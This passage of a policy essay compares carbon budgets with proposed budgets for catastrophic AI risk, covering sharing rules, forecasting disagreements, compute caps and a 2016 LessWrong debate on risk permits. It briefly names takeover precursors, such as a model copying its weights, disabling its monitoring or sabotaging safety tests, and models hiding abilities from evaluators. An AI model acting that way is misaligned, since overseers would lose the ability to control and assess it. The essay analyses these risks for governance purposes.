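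The practical argument for gradual convergence is that a treaty needs the consent of the largest emitters, who are unlikely to sign one that puts them 150 GtCO2 in debt on the first day. This is a reason to accept gradual convergence as a compromise, but it does not make it fair.

### An equal cap is a sharing rule

The AI Futures Project's example of a 1 percent monthly cap for each company also implies an equal split of the total. Three companies would each get a third of a 3 percent monthly total, whatever their size, just as a carbon budget divided equally among countries would give Luxembourg the same allowance as India.

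Other rules would be possible. Suppose three companies run a combined risk of 6 percent a month and a regulator wants to halve it to 3 percent:

| Company | Risk now | Share of customers | Equal caps | Caps by customers | Caps by current risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| B | 1.5% | 30% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.75% |
| C | 4% | 10% | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

Setting caps in proportion to current risk is the equivalent of grandfathering, and it gives the most dangerous company two-thirds of the total. Caps in proportion to customers look better, since the people who benefit from AI would decide how the total is divided, but they would let company A more than triple its risk. Even equal caps would let A double its risk.

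An unused emissions allowance has the same problem, but poor countries have a better case for using theirs because they need energy to develop. Company A gains nothing worthwhile from being allowed to create more risk. A regulator could require every company to reduce its risk as far as it reasonably can, and use the total only as an upper limit. British nuclear regulators similarly expect operators to reduce risk below the limit where reasonably practicable.

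Equal caps are simple, and a company cannot get a larger allowance by having been reckless in the past. They also make it harder for a government to reward its friends. But they favour small developers over large ones, and the total grows with the number of companies. That conflicts with the group's Plan A, which would spread power over AI across more companies and countries, as Axios reported. A government that fixed the total instead would have to shrink everyone's share whenever a developer joined, from 1 percent each for three companies to 0.5 percent for six.

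### Debts from the past

Counting past emissions against a country's share of the carbon budget makes sense because they are still doing damage. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, the 440 GtCO2 that the United States has emitted since 1850 account for about 0.2 °C of today's warming, compared with about 0.03 °C for India's 70 GtCO2.

Unlike past carbon emissions, past AI risk leaves no damage to repair and no victims if, say, a company ran a 1 percent chance of catastrophe last month and nothing happened. A rule that counted past risk against companies would also have to rely on estimates of how likely a catastrophe had been.

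A regulator could still reasonably charge companies for some past conduct. If a company published the weights of a dangerous model, or let someone steal them, the hazard continues and the company is responsible for it, much as a country is responsible for its CO2 that is still in the air. A company that skipped safety work may also still have customers and a technical lead that it gained by doing so. Some philosophers argue that countries that grew rich by burning coal owe something for that benefit even if they did not know about the harm, and the argument applies at least as well to a company that knew the risks.

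It may also be wrong to expose people to danger without their consent, even if they come to no harm. The police can charge a drunk driver who gets home safely. This is a reason to fine the company or take away its licence, but not to give it a smaller allowance next year, unless the cut is a punishment or the company's record suggests it will be careless again.

### What poor countries can claim

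The average American emits about 14 tonnes of CO2 a year from fossil fuels and cement, and the average Indian about 2. In 1993, the philosopher Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions and argued that it would be unfair to make poor people give up the first so that rich people could keep the second. A family that cooks with gas or lights its home with coal-fired electricity has to emit CO2 until it can afford something cleaner, so its claim to energy is also a claim to part of the carbon budget.

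AI's benefits do not depend on where the risk is taken. A clinic in India can use a model that a company trained in California, so India can demand access to good models without demanding a share of the risk. Access depends on prices, languages, electricity and trade policy. An allowance of catastrophic risk for India would not by itself improve any clinic.

The parallel is stronger if countries want AI developers of their own. They may, because countries that depend on foreign models can lose access to them, for instance in a trade dispute. Dividing the budget only among existing companies would then lock in the lead of the United States and China, much as grandfathering would lock in high emissions. Other countries' claim to a share would be based more on power and independence than on basic needs, and it would be strongest if advanced AI came to determine which countries are rich or safe.

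People who don't want to build AI also have a claim to a share of the total, since all 8.2 billion people would bear the risk of a takeover but only a few companies would receive the allowance. Suppose the world accepted a total of 3 percent a month and divided it by population. American companies would share about 0.13 percent. India would have 0.53 percent and might have nobody who wanted to use it. It could sell its share or refuse to, and if enough countries refused, the total would fall. This is probably not a practical way to run a treaty, but unlike a cap chosen in Washington, it gives the decision to the people who would bear the risk.

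### One careless developer

In climate policy, a country that breaks an agreement does damage in proportion to its emissions. If Germany doubled its emissions, it would add about 0.6 GtCO2 a year, and the world would use up the 130 GtCO2 budget nearly three weeks sooner. Other countries' cuts would still reduce total emissions.

*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, describes shared problems in which the outcome depends on the smallest contribution rather than the sum of everyone's efforts. In its example, each citizen of a low-lying island called Anarchia owns a slice of land and builds a dike along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the height of the others makes no difference. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem. The economist Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).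 Reducing emissions depends on the sum of countries' efforts, while eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did the least, because a single remaining outbreak could spread the disease again.

AI risk seems closer to smallpox. Suppose three companies each reduce their risk to 0.1 percent a month and hold it there for 18 months. The cumulative hazard is 0.054, and the chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent. If a fourth company runs a risk of 2.6 percent a month, the average that the AI Futures Project's example implies for a company at full speed, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.52 and the chance of catastrophe to about 41 percent. The fourth company accounts for about 90 percent of the hazard, so the chance would be 37 percent even if the other three reduced their risk to zero.

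These hazards still add up, so every reduction helps a little, whereas in a pure weakest-link problem only the worst company would matter. But AI resembles a weakest-link problem because the hazards can be very unequal. Two companies of the same size might differ in risk by a factor of 26, as in this example, and an outsider might not be able to tell which was riskier. Two countries with similar economies rarely differ that much in emissions, and satellites and fuel records make a large difference hard to hide.

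The comparison is also limited because a careless company can cause a catastrophe only if its models are capable enough. The weakest link is therefore the least careful company near the frontier. That group is small today, but it will grow if computing gets cheaper or someone steals a leading model.

Hirshleifer's third type, the "best shot", suggests the opposite. If a rocket can deflect an asteroid, the world needs only one country to build it. Some people hope that a careful developer with the most advanced AI could protect everyone from other people's dangerous systems, by finding security holes first or detecting a rogue model early. If so, it might be better to give that developer most of the budget than to divide it equally. The hope depends on defence being easier than attack, and on the leader being as careful as it claims, when every leading company has a reason to say it is careful.

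These differences affect how much a partial agreement can achieve. A climate treaty that covers 90 percent of emissions can achieve about 90 percent of what full coverage would, but an AI agreement that covers nine of ten frontier developers might achieve very little if the tenth is the reckless one. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could agree on a risk level, and that trusted assessments might let them reduce risk step by step as each saw the others doing the same. But it calls this very fragile, because a single frontier company could defect and restart the race.

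On the other hand, careful actors have a reason to help careless ones in weakest-link problems. Rich countries paid for smallpox vaccination in poor ones because they could not otherwise be safe themselves. Similarly, a careful AI company has a reason to give its rivals its best safety methods, even for free, and a careful country has a reason to help others protect their models from theft. A sharing rule would then need to specify who needs help to comply and who should pay for it.

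### Whether AI needs a sharing rule at all

The best argument for a sharing rule is that without one, the risk will still be divided, and the shares will go to whoever moves fastest. The climate cases also suggest that a government or company should not escape an obligation by saying that experts have not agreed on a formula. Switzerland made that argument and lost. A court could likewise ask a developer that does not use a budget what limit it uses instead, without having to choose the method itself.

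The best argument against dividing catastrophic AI risk among developers is that no company has a claim to any of it. People need to emit some CO2 to cook, heat their homes and travel to work, but nobody needs a 1 percent chance of ending human control. Aviation regulators set one standard for all airlines and ground planes that fail to meet it, instead of trying to divide a quota of fatal crashes fairly among airlines. Handing out shares of catastrophic risk could also make companies treat their shares as property and defend them as large emitters have defended their emissions.

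The second argument seems stronger for companies. Fairness between three AI developers matters very little compared with the size of the total, and a regulator could reasonably give the whole allowance to the safest one. The argument is weaker for countries, because most of them have no frontier developer but would still bear the risk. They could fairly demand a say in the size of the total.

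## Measured emissions and estimated AI risk

Any way of dividing a limited total requires tracking how much each party has used. Two competent accountants with the same CO2 data will get nearly the same answer, but experts who debated AI risk with each other for months still disagreed about as much as when they began.

### How accountants count CO2

Very little CO2 is metered as it enters the air. Accountants instead multiply the amount of fuel burned by an emission factor, the amount of CO2 that each unit of the fuel releases. They know roughly how much fuel people burn because companies sell it and governments tax it. The factor comes from chemistry. Burning a tonne of methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, releases about 2.7 tonnes of CO2, whoever burns it.

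Coal is less uniform, because its carbon content varies widely between mines. In 2015, Zhu Liu and colleagues analysed samples from Chinese mines and found that the standard emission factors for coal were far too high for China. They estimated China's 2013 emissions at about 14 percent below the figure in a leading database. The error was more than 1 GtCO2 in one year, but researchers could find it by testing coal.

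*Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest edition of the annual account, puts total emissions in 2025 at 42.8 GtCO2, give or take 3.2. The margins are one standard deviation, so the true value should fall inside them about two times in three. The account also estimates where the CO2 went. Here are its figures, converted from tonnes of carbon and rounded, so they do not sum exactly:

| CO2 in 2025 | GtCO2 | Margin |
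|---|---|---|
| Emitted from fossil fuels and cement | 38.5 | ±1.8 |
| Emitted from land use, such as clearing forests | 4.4 | ±2.6 |
| Stayed in the air | 16.1 | ±0.7 |
| Absorbed by the oceans | 11.7 | ±2.6 |
| Absorbed by land | 13.2 | ±3.3 |
| Unexplained | 1.8 | |

The last four rows are a check on the first two. Stations around the world measure how much CO2 is in the air, without relying on fuel statistics. Scientists add the increase to their estimates of what the oceans and land absorbed, and compare the total with emissions. In 2025 the two sides differed by 1.8 GtCO2, or about 4 percent of emissions.

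The mismatch has averaged about 2.2 GtCO2 a year since 1959, which adds up to nearly 150 GtCO2, more than the whole remaining budget for 1.5 °C. This matters less than its size suggests, because the budget calculation starts from measured warming and subtracts only the emissions of the last few years. The check would expose a global total that was wrong by half, but it is too crude to catch a single country leaving out a few hundred million tonnes, since the estimates can disagree by up to about 3.7 GtCO2 in a given year.

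Carbon accountants also revise past estimates. They first put the 2025 total at 42.2 GtCO2, then raised it to 42.8 a year later. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that the new edition raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 GtCO2 a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 43.3 GtCO2 for 2026, which can be checked against the estimate in next year's edition.

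### Where the carbon accounts are weak

Land-use emissions are much harder to count than fossil emissions because forest clearance isn't sold in measured quantities, as fuel is. Researchers use models that track how much forest people cut down, how much carbon it held and how fast it grows back. Forster and colleagues put the 90 percent uncertainty range at ±8 percent for fossil emissions and ±70 percent for land use. The uncertainty in land use can determine whether total emissions appear to be rising or falling. Fossil emissions probably fell slightly in 2026, and the projected rise in the total comes entirely from land use, mainly peat fires and damaged forests in south-east Asia.

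The other weakness is that governments and scientists count different things. National inventories for 2023 add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 10.6 billion less than Forster and colleagues' estimate. Most of the gap comes from forests. Trees grow faster when there is more CO2 in the air, and governments credit themselves with this extra growth if it happens on land they manage, while global models treat it as natural. Over the past decade, land use therefore removed 3.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year according to the inventories and added about 5 billion according to the models.

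The remaining carbon budget uses the models' definition. Governments' own figures come to about 33 GtCO2 a year instead of 42, so subtracting them from the remaining 130 GtCO2 would make the budget seem to last nearly four years instead of three. This is a serious problem, and it benefits countries with large forests. But it is mostly a disagreement about definitions, and researchers can convert one set of accounts into the other.

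### A tournament to estimate extinction risk

AI risk has no equivalent of the fuel sales used to estimate carbon emissions or the atmospheric measurements used to check those estimates, so any figures in an AI risk budget have to come from people's judgement. The most careful test of how well such judgements agree is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

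The tournament had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and made their last forecasts.

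Forecasting competitions normally pay people for accurate predictions, but they cannot pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For long-range questions, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, and they gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

These were the median estimates at the end:

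| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. The groups had exchanged thousands of forecasts and millions of words, and the researchers were puzzled that people with incentives to persuade each other had changed their estimates so little.

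This gap would matter to a regulator. Suppose society accepted a 1 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. If nothing changed, the world would use less than half of that budget according to the superforecasters' median estimate, but three times the budget according to the experts' median. By comparison, estimates of fossil carbon emissions are uncertain by about 5 percent.

Neither group is clearly more reliable. People who study existential risk usually chose the subject because they worry about it, and many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks unusually seriously. Superforecasters have good records, but those records come from questions that resolve within a year or two and concern events that have happened before in some form.

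The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how it brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the estimates closer together. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that finding out whether this happened would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

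By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But when the institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of extinction risk, it found little sign that accurate forecasters were more or less worried than the others. Predicting that AI will improve quickly is a different skill from predicting what a much more capable AI will do, so the experts' better short-term forecast is little reason to trust their 3 percent estimate more, or to think it too low.

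### Other numbers answer other questions

Writers on AI risk often quote estimates of different outcomes as if they measured the same thing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. But the figures they cite include a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023, and a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going badly wrong for civilisation, from Dario Amodei, which could happen without human extinction.

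They also cite a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, published its own estimates in 2022. The table shows what each number refers to:

| Who | What they estimated | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
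| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | Human inability to control AI causes that outcome, with no date | 10% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI first | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover during an 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% |

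The 75 percent estimate assumes a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts it could still think the chance of a takeover this century is much lower if they expect governments to slow AI down. The estimate also comes from a worked example, not a survey of experts.

The two survey rows show how unstable such estimates are, even among similar people. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. But the researchers asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high as those asked the broader one. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording, which put a vivid cause in respondents' minds.

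A regulator would also have to choose how to combine the answers. The median answer to the broader question was 5 percent, but the mean was about 16 percent because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The AI Futures Project's weighted average would give that minority much more influence than a median would.

Samotsvety's members and the tournament's superforecasters both have good forecasting records, but Samotsvety's estimate of AI takeover is about 66 times the superforecasters' estimate of extinction. AI could take over without killing everyone, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Samotsvety's estimate is also not independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Eli Lifland, who published Samotsvety's forecasts, now works there. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

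### What developers publish

AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else does, but they rarely publish probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who publish with MIRI, examined versions of five developers' safety policies from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five had any process for assigning probabilities. The paper argues that companies avoid such numbers because an honest total would look unacceptable. This may be true, but a company would also have trouble defending any number it published, for the reasons the tournament showed.

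AI companies mostly describe risk in words and levels rather than probabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. METR's outside assessment gives no probability of catastrophe either.

Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) treats Anthropic's safety levels as an attempt to measure something that nobody can observe. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy she studied, but her main point still applies to ratings of this kind. The levels are ordinal, so they rank models without showing how far apart they are. She asks whether the levels track the real risk, and whether two evaluators would give the same model the same level. Ranks also can't be added, which makes them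 hard to use in a budget. If three companies each have a model at level 3, the industry does not have a risk of 9, and nobody can tell whether a new company at level 2 uses up a tenth of the budget or a thousandth.

Words for probability can mean different things to different people. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA asked colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The IPCC deals with this by assigning fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely". AI companies could do the same. If one company uses "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 a year and another uses it to mean 1 in 200, a regulator needs to know that before adding up their estimates.

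### Twelve quiet months

Bad estimates would matter less if experience corrected them, as it does for carbon. Suppose one assessor puts the whole industry's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a month, another puts it at 1 percent, and a year passes without a catastrophe.

The chance of a quiet year is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over the year. The optimist's H of 0.012 gives a 98.8 percent chance, and the pessimist's H of 0.12 gives 88.7 percent. Both assessors expected a quiet year, so observing one is weak evidence about who is right. It favours the optimist by about 1.1 to 1. A regulator who began by thinking the two equally credible would now assign a 53 percent probability to the optimist being right and 47 percent to the pessimist.

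The ratio grows as e^(0.009 × months), so it would take 256 quiet months, or more than 21 years, to reach odds of 10 to 1. Telling 0.1 percent a month from 0.01 percent would take more than 200 years. Even this assumes that the hazard rate stays constant, and it would not, because companies would replace their models many times. Last year's silence is evidence about last year's models. (Whether a quiet year gives society some of its budget back is a separate question.)

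The space shuttle shows how this can go wrong. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, reported that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers had put it closer to 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown successfully 24 times before the accident. The chance of that was about 79 percent at the engineers' rate and almost 100 percent at the managers' rate, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by about 1.3 to 1. The loss of the 25th flight then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole programme, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in 68.

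Collman and colleagues contrast AI companies with organisations such as NASA that publish numerical estimates of catastrophic failure. They are right that publishing is better, because it lets people dispute the managers' estimate. But NASA learned which estimate was closer only by losing a crew, and after an AI takeover nobody would be able to use the lesson.

### Evidence other than survival

Regulators have other evidence to use. Three kinds seem the most promising, though each still needs a judgement that nobody can check.

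To enforce a cap, a regulator only needs to know that the hazard is below some level. Months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of this. After n such months, the upper bound on the hazard rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n a month, so a year without a catastrophe only shows that the rate was below 25 percent a month. Showing that it was below 1 percent a month would take 25 years.

Evidence about what a model cannot do is a better source of upper bounds. A model that loses track of any task longer than a few minutes cannot take over a data centre, whatever its goals. This argument is strong for weak models. But as Collman and colleagues point out, tests establish only the minimum a model can do, because testers may miss the best way of using it and a capable model may hide its abilities. The argument therefore gets weaker as models become more capable and the risk grows.

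One advantage of upper bounds for budgeting is that they can be added. The chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is never more than the sum of the companies' separate chances. So a regulator with a reliable bound for each company could add them to get a bound on the total risk, even if the companies' models shared a flaw.

Regulators can also study precursors, smaller events that could have led to a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators in the United States have done this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts estimate how likely it was to damage the reactor core. Collman and colleagues describe similar reviews of near misses in the petroleum industry, which try to make management deal with dangers it had not recorded. In AI, a precursor might be a model that copies its own weights, disables its monitoring or sabotages a safety test.

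Precursors are useful because they happen often enough to count. Suppose a regulator records 24 serious incidents in a year, or two a month. That count has an uncertainty of about 20 percent, which is good even by the standards of carbon accounts. The hazard rate is then the rate of incidents times the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 2,000, the hazard is 0.1 percent a month, and if it is 1 in 200, the hazard is 1 percent a month. The regulator cannot tell from the count which figure is right. Nuclear engineers can estimate the equivalent chance because pumps and valves have failure records, but no such records exist for the last steps of an AI takeover.

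Incident counts also depend on how hard people look for them. A company with good monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one, and a regulator that charged companies for each incident would discourage them from looking. Trends within a single company are probably more informative. If its incidents fall by half while its monitoring stays the same and its models become more capable, something has improved.

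Regulators could also use structured risk models, like the step-by-step ones that Campos and colleagues propose. The best-known example for AI takeover is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
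| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity loses power permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 5 percent, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He put two of the steps at 40 percent each. Someone who accepted his other four probabilities but put both of these steps at 80 percent would get a total of about 21 percent, and putting both at 10 percent would give 0.3 percent. Reasonable people hold both views, so a model like this can reproduce most of the disagreement in the tournament.

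Even so, a regulator can use the breakdown to see which numbers matter most and what research might change them. The third step is partly a technical question that alignment researchers can work on. A breakdown can also miss routes to disaster. Kasirzadeh gives the example of several models that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. Collman and colleagues propose that companies estimate the chance that they have overlooked something, which is sensible, although this estimate has the least evidence behind it.

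### Counting compute instead

Many proposals count computing power instead of estimating risk. In a World Economic Forum article giving his own views, Christoph argues that compute is a physical quantity that regulators can verify "much as carbon emissions can be measured at the smokestack". But accountants calculate most CO2 emissions by multiplying the fuel burned by an emission factor, and compute is more like the fuel than the emissions. Regulators can count it, but they have no emission factor to convert it into risk, which is why Christoph adds that "Compute is not harm".

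His proposal tries to supply the factor. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, which sets how many permits it needs per unit of compute. With 100 permits, a company with a multiplier of 0.5 could use 200 units of compute, and one with a multiplier of 2 could use 50. If the evaluators have the ratio right, this is much better than treating the companies alike. It is also easier than estimating a hazard rate, because the evaluators only have to compare companies with each other. But the total risk is still unknown, and a company that persuaded the evaluators to halve its multiplier could double its compute.

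Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk weights in banking rules, which set how much capital a bank must hold against each kind of asset. The weights are a precedent, but they also show how such a system can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American rules gave highly rated mortgage securities a low weight, which made them attractive to banks, and many of these securities turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

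Burning a tonne of methane releases the same amount of CO2 in any year, but the risk per unit of compute changes. In Gan's model of takeoff, total compute grows eightfold over 18 months at full speed, while the hazard rate rises about 250-fold, so the hazard per unit of compute rises about 30-fold. A large programme of safety research would lower it again. These are assumptions, not measurements, but both changes are plausible. The same number of chips poses much more risk when the models running on them can do AI research, and less when developers know how to control those models.

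In Gan's comparison of pacing rules, a regulator has to choose between uncertainty about the risk and uncertainty about the delay. A compute rule fixes the dates at which AI reaches each level of capability, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A hazard ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary. Inspectors need to know how a company uses its chips to enforce a compute rule, whereas they need to know the hazard itself to enforce a ceiling.

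Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is much stricter than Christoph's permits. It limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they use, the basic arithmetic that chips perform. Countries would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover new runs the size of those that produced DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The limits apply to each run and not to the total, so developers could do any number of runs below them.

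Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They set the thresholds low because setting them too high could be disastrous. Unlike a carbon budget, these thresholds are not calculated from an acceptable level of harm.

Verification is the treaty's strong point. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and developers need thousands of them for frontier work. Governments could trace chips through the supply chain, watch for unusual power use, protect whistleblowers and carry out inspections. Once they found the chips, they would check whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of their peak speed. That many chips would be expensive, fill a room and use a lot of power, so a determined inspector would have a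 good chance of finding them.

A fixed limit on compute allows a more capable model every year. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this continued, a run at the treaty's limit two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP today, more than either of the 2025 models used.

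To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months. After about four and a half years, the limit would be 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100 chips could perform in a month. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find every group of ten chips in the world. The treaty therefore also bans research into better algorithms, although such research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers can work out a better algorithm without using enough compute for an inspector to notice.

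## Does surviving a risk restore the budget? The 2016 debate on risk contracts

Even a regulator that could measure AI risk exactly would have to decide whether a dangerous year's risk still counts against its budget once the year has passed without harm. It could treat that risk as used up, or it could restore the full budget because the danger is over. Users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, argued over this in 2016 after one of them proposed tradable permits for risking the end of the world.

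### Permits to endanger the world

*Risk contracts* proposes treating the chance of destroying the world the way a carbon market treats CO2. Everyone would start with a small allowance, and someone who wanted to run a dangerous experiment could do so after buying enough of other people's allowances. A pseudonymous user called SquirrelInHell posted the proposal, whose full title calls it "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World", on 30 September 2016, according to the list of recent posts in MrMind's *Open thread, Oct. 03* (2016).

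Under the post's sample rules, the holder of a contract starts with a budget of 5 × 10^−12, or five chances in a trillion of destroying the world. For every action, the holder subtracts the probability that the action destroys the world, and must never let the budget fall below zero. In the comments, SquirrelInHell suggested giving 10^−15, one chance in a quadrillion, to each person alive in 2016. With about 7.5 billion people, the world's total would have been about 7.5 chances in a million. A company that ran a 1 percent risk for a single month, as the AI Futures Project's example allows, would need about 1,300 times that total.

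The rules for selling are stricter than in any carbon market. If a buyer breaks the contract, this counts against the seller's budget as though the world had ended, so the seller must first subtract the probability that the buyer will break it. To sell to someone with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the contract, the holder of the sample budget would have to subtract 10^−6, which is 200,000 times the whole budget. Almost no one is reliable enough to buy under these rules, so there would be almost no trade. Carbon markets avoid this problem because the seller of a permit is not responsible for what the buyer does, and a buyer who cheats does only limited damage.

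SquirrelInHell thought AI was a special case, because the people who build an AI system can influence how reliably it keeps a contract. An agent that created another intelligent agent would have to give it part of its own budget. The post considers a chain of AIs, each building the next, and assumes that one unit of safety work halves the chance that a new AI goes wrong.

Suppose each AI uses half of its budget on the risk of building its successor and passes the other half to that successor. Starting from 5 × 10^−12, the first successor is allowed a 2.5 × 10^−12 chance of going wrong, and each later one is allowed half the chance of the one before. However long the chain gets, the total risk never exceeds the original budget. But each AI needs one more unit of safety work than the one before. If an AI built with no safety work were certain to go wrong, the first successor would need 39 units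 and the tenth would need 48. The first ten would need a total of 435 units, and the first hundred would need 8,850. In a long chain, the total work grows with the square of the number of AIs.

The halving is an assumption, and no known kind of safety work keeps halving the risk 39 times. But the example shows why it matters whether survival restores the budget. If each AI got a fresh budget of 5 × 10^−12 because its predecessors had caused no disaster, the safety work per AI could stay the same, and the risks would add up without limit as the chain got longer.

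### Seven rounds of Russian roulette

The main critic in the comments first objected that nobody can measure such tiny probabilities. SquirrelInHell replied that a budget needs only upper bounds on them, which engineers can sometimes establish by adding safeguards. The critic's other objection would apply even if the measurements were perfect.

Imagine someone who drives to the cinema instead of watching a film at home, and so accepts an extra one-in-ten-million chance of dying. That risk is a real drawback before the trip, but once they are safely home, they have lost nothing. In the critic's words, "the budget replenishes". The critic thought people should take a risk when its benefits outweigh its downsides, and that a budget would make them too cautious or too reckless.

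SquirrelInHell answered "Not at all". In *Risk contracts*, an action uses up the budget according to "what fraction of the future multiverse (weighted by probability) you spoiled". The fraction is taken over all the ways the future could have gone when the driver set out. The driver died in one in ten million of them, and getting home safely does not change that.

The critic then gave the example of Russian roulette. Someone who plays one round with a six-chambered revolver loses a sixth of their possible futures, but if the chamber is empty, they still have their whole future. Under SquirrelInHell's rule, a player who started with a budget of 1 could play only six times. Yet if one round is worth the risk, seven might be too, and a player who spins the cylinder each time has a 28 percent chance of surviving all seven.

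The critic concluded that the rule subtracts probabilities when it should multiply the chances of survival. Seven rounds counted separately use up 7/6 of the budget, but the same rounds counted as one event use up only 1 − (5/6)^7, or about 72 percent. The amount used therefore depends on how the player describes the rounds.

SquirrelInHell knew this, but said the effect was negligible for small probabilities. That is true of the probabilities in the post, but not of those in recent proposals for AI:

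| Risk taken | Sum of the separate risks | Actual chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's allowance under *Risk contracts* | 0.00075% | 0.00075% |
| 1% a year for ten years | 10% | 9.6% |
| 1% per company-month for 54 company-months | 54% | 42% |
| Seven rounds of Russian roulette | 117% | 72% |

Simple subtraction errs only on the side of caution, and for small risks that is a reasonable price for a rule anyone can apply.

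Cumulative hazard (H) removes the problem for large risks as well. One round of Russian roulette has an H of 0.182, and seven rounds have an H of 1.28. The formula P = 1 − e^(−H) gives a 72 percent chance of death, whether the player treats the rounds as seven events or one. The critic was right about the arithmetic, but that is only a reason to measure the budget in H, and it does not settle whether a player who has survived six rounds should still count them.

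### A fixed ledger and a restarted one

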